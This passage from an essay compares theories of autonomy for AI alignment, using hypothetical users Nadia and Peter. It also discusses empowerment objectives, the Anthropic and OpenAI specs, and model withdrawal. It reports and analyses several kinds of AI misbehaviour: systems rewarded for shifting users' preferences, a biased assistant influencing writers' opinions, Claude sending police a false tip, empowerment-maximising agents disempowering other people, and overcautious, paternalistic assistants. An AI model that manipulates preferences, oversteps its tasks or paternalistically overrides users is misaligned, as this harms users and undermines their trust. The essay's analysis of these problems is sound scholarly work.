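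The report is a political document about one rival country, and its comparison with Huawei is imperfect. A company that has downloaded a model keeps a working copy, so the developer cannot silently change it as Nadia's assistant was changed. A customer who uses an American model on its developer's servers lacks that protection. But the downloaded copy grows outdated, and the company may depend on the developer for a better one. The chairs also say that a model brings its developers' priorities and assumptions into the organisation that adopts it. That applies to developers anywhere, and it matters for self-government because an institution may act on those assumptions without having considered them.

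When the origins of AI products are hidden, institutions can also share an error without knowing it. Suppose Nadia applies to three hospitals that screen candidates with products from different vendors, all built on the same downloaded model. The model undervalues people who have spent many years on one ward. Nadia receives three rejections and takes them for three separate opinions of her experience. If the hospitals compare their decisions, they may also mistake them for independent judgments. They could discover the shared error by asking each vendor which model its product is built on and having staff interview some of the rejected candidates.

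## What alignment should protect on each account

Each of those hospitals might be pleased with its screening product, because it asked for a quick shortlist and got one. An AI system that gives people what they ask for at the time satisfies their immediate preferences. This is a reasonable aim for developers, because people usually know what they want better than a company does, and an assistant that questioned every request would soon become frustrating to use.

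Suppose Nadia comes home at eleven after a terrible shift and tells her AI assistant to resign for her. An assistant that serves her immediate preferences writes a good letter and sends it. She is grateful that night but regrets it in the morning.

Such an assistant could also succeed by changing what people want into something easier to provide. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward a system for shifting them in ways people may not want. It also compares eight definitions of alignment that allow for changing preferences, each of which either leaves room for unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious. This is discouraging for anyone hoping for a formula, but the theories of autonomy at least suggest what a developer should protect.

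### Reflection, answerability and continuity

On procedural accounts, alignment should protect people's reflection from corruption. An assistant built for this would show Nadia the weights behind a ranking, quote the notes both for and against its suggestion, record how her decision developed, and leave the conclusion to her.

The assistant has to judge when she is reflecting well enough, and it is hard to set the standard. The assistant would accept even the hypnotist's victim if the standard were too low, and would become one of Kant's guardians if it were too high. Training can also distort this judgment. People in the writing experiments were comfortable with opinions that a biased assistant had given them, so a developer who rewarded an assistant whenever users endorsed their own wishes on reflection might end up with one that was good at winning endorsements. Rewarding reflective endorsement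 could therefore have the same fault as serving immediate preferences.

On relational accounts, developers should protect answerability, self-trust and a real power to refuse. Nadia's assistant would ask for her reasons before giving its own, and would defer to her on ward work. Much of the remaining protection depends on the company, since even a perfectly behaved assistant can't give Nadia power over the firm that runs it. The company needs to let her take her notes elsewhere, tell her about changes and give her somebody to complain to.

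A developer could do all this and still impose a particular idea of the good life. Some people have strong reasons not to explain themselves to their families, like the pregnant woman in Kempt and colleagues' example, and others prefer to make up their minds in private. An assistant that kept telling them to talk to someone would be annoying or even harmful.

If the assistant is part of Nadia's mind, developers should protect the integrity of the coupled system. Her notes would stay accurate and available, the assistant would keep working as she has learned to expect, and nobody would alter it unless she had consented at least to that kind of change. The company could let her keep an old version for a while, give long notice before withdrawing it, and export her notes in a form another assistant can use.

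But a coupled system can work perfectly and still be bad for the person in it. The extender that tempted the dieter with takeaways was faithful to its records, and a rule of continuity would have preserved it. The rule also gives little guidance about uses that don't extend the mind, such as asking once for a ranking and reading the top result.

The table shows how an assistant might treat Nadia's late-night request under each target.

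| What the developer protects | What the assistant does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate preferences | Sends the resignation | She regrets it in the morning |
| Uncorrupted reflection | Writes the letter, offers to hold it overnight and shows her what she wrote after earlier bad shifts | Its choice of notes settles the matter |
| Answerability and power to refuse | Asks what she would tell her partner, then does as she says | She has nobody to tell, or reasons she would rather keep private |
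| Integrity of the coupled system | Uses her notes accurately and works as it did last week | It has always sent her letters at once, so it sends this one too |

### Empowerment as a formal objective

To protect any of these things except immediate preferences, an assistant needs information that is hard to get, such as how well someone is reflecting. Some AI researchers would rather use a quantity that a computer can estimate without knowing what anybody wants. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, proposed measuring how much control an agent has over what it will later observe. In a common form, the definition is

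E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here s is the person's present situation, A is the action they take, S′ is what happens next, and p(a) is the probability of each action. I is mutual information, which is how much an observer learns about the person's action by seeing what happens next. It is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

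Suppose Nadia can apply for the management job, apply for the clinical job, stay on the ward or leave nursing, and each choice is certain to have a different result. Someone who saw the result would know which choice she had made, so her empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Now suppose the hospital has secretly promised both jobs to other people. She still has four choices, but three of them leave her on the ward, so there are only two distinguishable outcomes and her empowerment is 1 bit. If all four choices left her on the ward, it would be zero.

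The case of the promised jobs also shows why the formula includes a maximum. If Nadia chose among her four actions equally often, she would stay on the ward three times out of four, and the result would carry only about 0.81 bits, compared with one bit if she left nursing half the time. The formula uses the maximum because it is meant to measure what she could bring about, regardless of what she is likely to do.

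An assistant trained to increase a person's empowerment tries to give their choices more influence over what happens, without first guessing what they want. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to estimate empowerment in more complicated settings than earlier methods could handle. The resulting assistant outperformed those methods on simple test tasks and also worked in Overcooked, a video game in which cooks share a kitchen.

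Several of the same researchers then applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025). They trained a code-completion assistant to write the predictable stretches and stop where the next words become uncertain, on the theory that the programmer has something to decide there. The training needed only existing text, with no ratings from users. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 31% higher rate. In separate tests, a simulated programmer solved hard problems nearly three times as often with this assistant as with one trained in the ordinary way.

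The study had only eighteen participants, and they were programming, not choosing careers. Still, an assistant that stops making suggestions at decisions is nearly the opposite of the one in the writing experiments, which offered an opinion whenever the writer paused to think. Its main weakness is that it assumes predictable text contains no important choices. "I am delighted to accept" is a very predictable reply to a job offer, but it is also an important choice.

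Empowering one person can also disempower another. Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, built simple simulated worlds in which an assistant shares a space with more than one person. Assistants that maximised one person's empowerment could greatly reduce another's influence and rewards. Training an assistant to increase everyone's empowerment together reduced this harm, but the user then did less well. Nadia's assistant could do something similar by booking every interview slot that might suit her, which would keep her options open but prevent other nurses from booking those slots.

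Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose a possible remedy in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. AI systems would pursue a measure of total human power that penalizes inequality, so extra power counts for less when it goes to someone who already has plenty. Designers would then have to decide how much less, a political question that the original formula seemed to let them avoid.

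### What counting options leaves out

The formula doesn't include what Nadia wants. If a hypnotist made her want to manage, her empowerment would stay the same, because the same four actions would have the same four results. An assistant could likewise talk her into a career without reducing her empowerment.

The formula also treats all distinguishable outcomes alike. A choice among four careers counts as 2 bits, the same as a choice among four kinds of sandwich. A designer could give more weight to the outcomes Nadia cares about, but then the assistant would have to find out what she cares about, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't have to.

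People sometimes govern themselves by removing options. A smoker who asks a friend to lock up his cigarettes has one fewer choice that evening, and is more in control of his life as a result. An assistant that maximised his options over the next hour would try to get him the key. One that maximised them over a longer period might leave the cigarettes locked up if quitting would keep him healthy enough to do more things, but it would be doing so for that reason and not because he had decided to quit.

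Empowerment is closer to Oshana's idea of autonomy than to Frankfurt's or Christman's. The contented serf scores low because his choices change little, however he feels about it. A developer could therefore use the measure to detect when someone is losing power. If Nadia's choices about her working week had less and less effect on how it went, that would be worth knowing even if she had no complaints.

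### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

The largest developers write long documents about how their models should behave, rather than training their assistants to maximise a formula of this kind. The current documents cover autonomy at some length.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should help users by considering what they ask for, why they want it, the standards they take for granted, their autonomy and their wellbeing. It distinguishes this from pleasing them. Respecting users' autonomy includes respecting their right to make decisions within their own lives. For example, if a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to fix it that way. Wellbeing includes long-term flourishing, which Claude should care about without being paternalistic.

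The constitution uses something close to a procedural test for reliance, which is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for working code may not want to learn programming, and then it is fine for Claude to just write the code. Anthropic wants Claude to change people's minds only by legitimate means, such as evidence and good arguments, and treats any influence Claude would not be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

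OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it is now organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists these as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

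The new Spec also addresses the problem that Nadia's resignation raises. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations and help the user think. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would be "substituting its own judgment", so it must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision the user has made. This would rule out an assistant that accepts a job for Nadia because it is sure she will say yes.

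Both companies lean towards procedural accounts, since both ask what people would think on reflection, and each adds something relational. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) discouraged language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the assistant. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that it can take a side when asked.

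The companies differ more in how much a user can change. OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and most rules are defaults that users or developers can override. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written in March for an earlier version of the spec, explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's own view of what is good for society, it would in effect be judging morality for everyone. Anthropic prefers to cultivate Claude's judgment and keeps strict rules to a minimum. A user who tells an OpenAI model to stop encouraging independent thought may therefore be able to switch that default off, whereas Claude is supposed to weigh the request against the user's long-term interests.

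Users can predict a default and see that they have changed it, but someone who has become too dependent can switch off the behaviour meant to help. If the decision is left to Claude instead, it might detect the dependence or mistakenly infer it.

These documents do the least to protect what matters on the extended account. OpenAI explains that the Spec describes the model and not the whole product, which also includes features such as memory. The documents don't determine whether Nadia can keep her notes or refuse an update. Both companies also concede that their models don't always behave as described, and OpenAI wrote in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

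### Aligning the person and the AI together

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, think alignment researchers should assess the person and the AI as a single system, because AI now affects what people notice, which alternatives occur to them and when they feel a decision is due. They think it is a mistake to focus on rules for the model, which treat it as separate from the user. They want the person and the AI to constrain each other, which they call cognitive co-regulation. People would keep responsibility for goals and value judgments, while the AI would find patterns and explore possibilities. Designers would build in requirements such as giving justifications, signalling uncertainty and drawing on several sources.

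The proposal covers a kind of failure that the other targets can miss. Nadia's assistant might answer every question honestly, yet the notes it brings up could still determine which questions she asks. A reviewer who checked only its answers would find nothing wrong. Gutoreva and colleagues borrow the term "System 0" from other researchers for this filtering, which happens before a person consciously starts to think. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the idea directly.

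Gutoreva and colleagues also answer several objections. One is that software has no goals or intentions and so can't regulate anything together with a person. They reply that they are concerned only with the effects of the interaction, which experiments can measure whatever the software is like inside. Another is that engineers can already address the problem by choosing a suitable level of automation, as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed. They respond that this assumes people can always step back and supervise. An AI agent that works through a long task may have changed how its supervisor thinks before the supervisor tries to step back.

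Measuring co-regulation is harder. Gutoreva and colleagues suggest using the mutual information between a person's decisions and the AI's over time, which also appears in the definition of empowerment. But mutual information is symmetric. If Nadia and her assistant each answer yes or no to a hundred evenly balanced questions and always agree, they share one bit per question, whether the assistant has learned her judgment or she has given hers up. Their other suggestion, measuring how far people's answers diverge from the AI's under matched conditions, is more promising. Yet disagreement can be worthless too, as it was when benefits officials overrode their model at random. Gutoreva and colleagues call the measurement problem open and say the framework has not been directly validated.

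Their claim that safety cannot come from constraining an external system goes too far. When Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, no user's thinking was involved, and blocking the AI agent from submitting forms would have prevented it. Their approach may be necessary when AI gradually influences a person's attention, but many other problems don't require it.

Co-regulation also leaves it unclear who prevails when the person and the AI disagree. Under Gutoreva and colleagues' definition, neither party fully controls the outcome. That may accurately describe how Nadia and her assistant work out a ranking, but it is a strange ideal for deciding her career. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) also treats the person and the AI as a coupled system, but it gives the user the right to endorse, contest and override what the AI does. It is designed for extended reality, such as glasses that add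 images to what the wearer sees. In one example, a floating calendar highlights weeks of recovery and asks the wearer to confirm before overriding a rest day.

### When a limit is itself an interference

A request for confirmation is a mild form of friction. Some assistants go further and remind users to take a break, advise them to start a new conversation when the current one gets long, or pass sensitive messages to a different model. Bye and Kuhlmann (2026), in *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, object that such limits may intervene in the user's own thinking. If an assistant has become part of how someone reasons, restricting it also restricts that person's reasoning. They appeal to cognitive liberty, the right to control one's own mental processes without interference.

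Bye and Kuhlmann do not intend their argument to depend on the extended view. They hold that even if an assistant only supports thinking from outside, a company that disrupts it needs a justification proportionate to what it interrupts. A reader who denies that Otto's notebook is part of his mind can still accept this. Taking away someone's paper in the middle of a long multiplication spoils the calculation, whether or not the paper is part of their mind.

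Bye and Kuhlmann's main example is OpenAI's retirement of its GPT-4o model in 2026, which they report affected an estimated 800,000 users. Many protested that they had lost something valuable. Commentators took the protests as further evidence of unhealthy attachment, and so as a reason to retire the model. Bye and Kuhlmann add that developers count the mistake of leaving a harmful attachment alone, but not the mistake of breaking up a way of thinking that works. They expect the second mistake to fall hardest on neurodivergent people, some of whom find it easier to think with a partner that doesn't require them to read faces or hide their differences. By comparison, doctors who prescribe addictive drugs screen each patient for risk rather than presume that everyone who takes the drug is compromised.

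Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies can engineer attachment for profit, and that children and people in crisis can come to harm. They object to blanket rules and to how the burden of justification is assigned, and their objection seems right in the case of product withdrawal. People who had organised their thinking around a model lost it because of a decision they had no part in, and telling them that they should not have cared doesn't address that loss.

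The argument is weaker where it relies on users' own accounts. People know best what they use an assistant for, but the experiment on conspiracy theories showed that they don't always know how it affects them.

The justification a limit needs also depends on whether it restricts the assistant or the user. A developer who trains an assistant not to flatter restricts the assistant, and the user can still think, ask and argue about whatever they like. Every version of the assistant would influence the user's thinking, including one that flatters. Closing a conversation partway through, or refusing to return to a subject, restricts the user. These limits need the stronger justification that Bye and Kuhlmann demand, while a reminder that the user can turn off needs much less.

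### A user who wants to defer always

Peter, a hypothetical fifty-year-old carpenter, thinks he is bad at running his life. He has twice put his savings into friends' businesses that failed, and he once moved abroad for a relationship that lasted a month. He spends a year considering what to do and talks it over with his sister and a counsellor. Then he asks his AI assistant to make every major decision for him from now on: where he lives, what work he takes, how he invests and whether he has knee surgery. He will do whatever it chooses.

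An assistant that served immediate preferences would start at once. Peter would probably be pleased, as users tended to be in conversations with a high potential for disempowerment, but we can't tell from that whether he is still governing himself.

On Frankfurt's account he is autonomous, since he wants to defer and has no reservations. Christman would ask how the wish arose. If the assistant had spent that year remarking on his mistakes, he might reject the wish on learning that those remarks had shaped it. In this case the wish grew out of his own experience and conversations with people who know him, so it passes Christman's test. An assistant that protects reflection has no grounds for refusing him, but it has reason to keep the question open, because he may change his mind.

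Westlund would ask whether Peter can answer for the arrangement. He can explain that he panics, trusts the wrong people, and would rather have a steady life than an impulsive one of his own making. It is less clear that he could answer for each decision. When his sister asks why he is moving to Leeds, he can explain why he lets the assistant choose, but maybe not why anyone would choose Leeds. McLeod's point about justified self-trust is also relevant. Peter has been foolish about money and love, and that may have led him to distrust himself about work too, although he has run a workshop for twenty years and never lost a customer through a bad decision.

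Oshana would say that he is not autonomous if the assistant really controls the direction of his life, however carefully he chose that arrangement. Even on her account, much depends on whether he can take back control and what the company can do in the meantime.

Hernández-Orallo and Vold would call a system that decides without Peter a collaborator rather than part of him, and he has asked for such a system. The extended account therefore does not show that he is still making the decisions himself. It does support care in how the service ends. If Peter has depended on the assistant for years, the company should not be able to withdraw it overnight.

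Peter can cancel the arrangement on any morning and choose for himself, so he keeps nearly all his options, and his formal empowerment, measured in bits, hardly falls. But an assistant trained to maximise his empowerment would make very bad decisions for him. Buying a house closes off other places to live, and taking a job closes off other jobs, so the assistant would tend to keep him renting and between jobs.

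The developers' documents don't settle the case either. Under OpenAI's Spec, the assistant must not treat its prediction of Peter's choice as a choice he has made, but Peter has chosen to let it decide. Under Anthropic's constitution, Peter's right to run his own life favours agreeing, as does the fact that, on reflection, he endorses his reliance on the assistant. Concern for his long-term flourishing might count against it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have answers that are too obvious to help a model with difficult cases. In the angry email example, nearly everyone would advise waiting, but Peter has already waited a year.

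*HumanAgencyBench* would reward an assistant for handing each decision back to Peter, and Gutoreva and colleagues would keep goals and value judgments in human hands whatever he wanted. Either policy would overrule his considered choice in the name of his autonomy, which is the kind of paternalism Khader warns against. A friend could decline to run Peter's life without wronging him, but that would be one person's decision, while a developer's policy would settle the matter for everyone like Peter.

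The assistant should therefore accept most of what he asks, but it can't accept all. To choose between Leeds and the coast, it needs to know what matters to Peter, such as being near his sister or having room for a workshop. If it also decided what should matter to him, its decisions would have nothing to be faithful to. He can let the assistant weigh his priorities, but he has to keep supplying them, and they will change as he gets older. Some decisions also need him in person. A surgeon who operates on his knee has to explain the risks to Peter and get his consent, even if Peter consents because the assistant told him to.

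The assistant also should not agree to ignore Peter if he changes his mind. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be free to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the freedom that justified letting them choose. People sometimes bind themselves sensibly for a limited time and purpose, as the smoker did with his cigarettes. Peter could ask for a week's delay before he can move any savings, and the assistant could hold him to it. But a promise to overrule him permanently about everything would leave him no way to correct a mistake.

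Peter's right to take decisions back will also be of little use if he forgets how to make them. After ten years of following instructions, he might be free to choose a job but not know how. The assistant could suggest that he write down his own choice before he sees its decision, and keep both. He can turn this off if he finds it tedious. If he keeps it up for a couple of years, he will be able to see which of his choices would have been foolish, and he may find that he needs help with little besides money.
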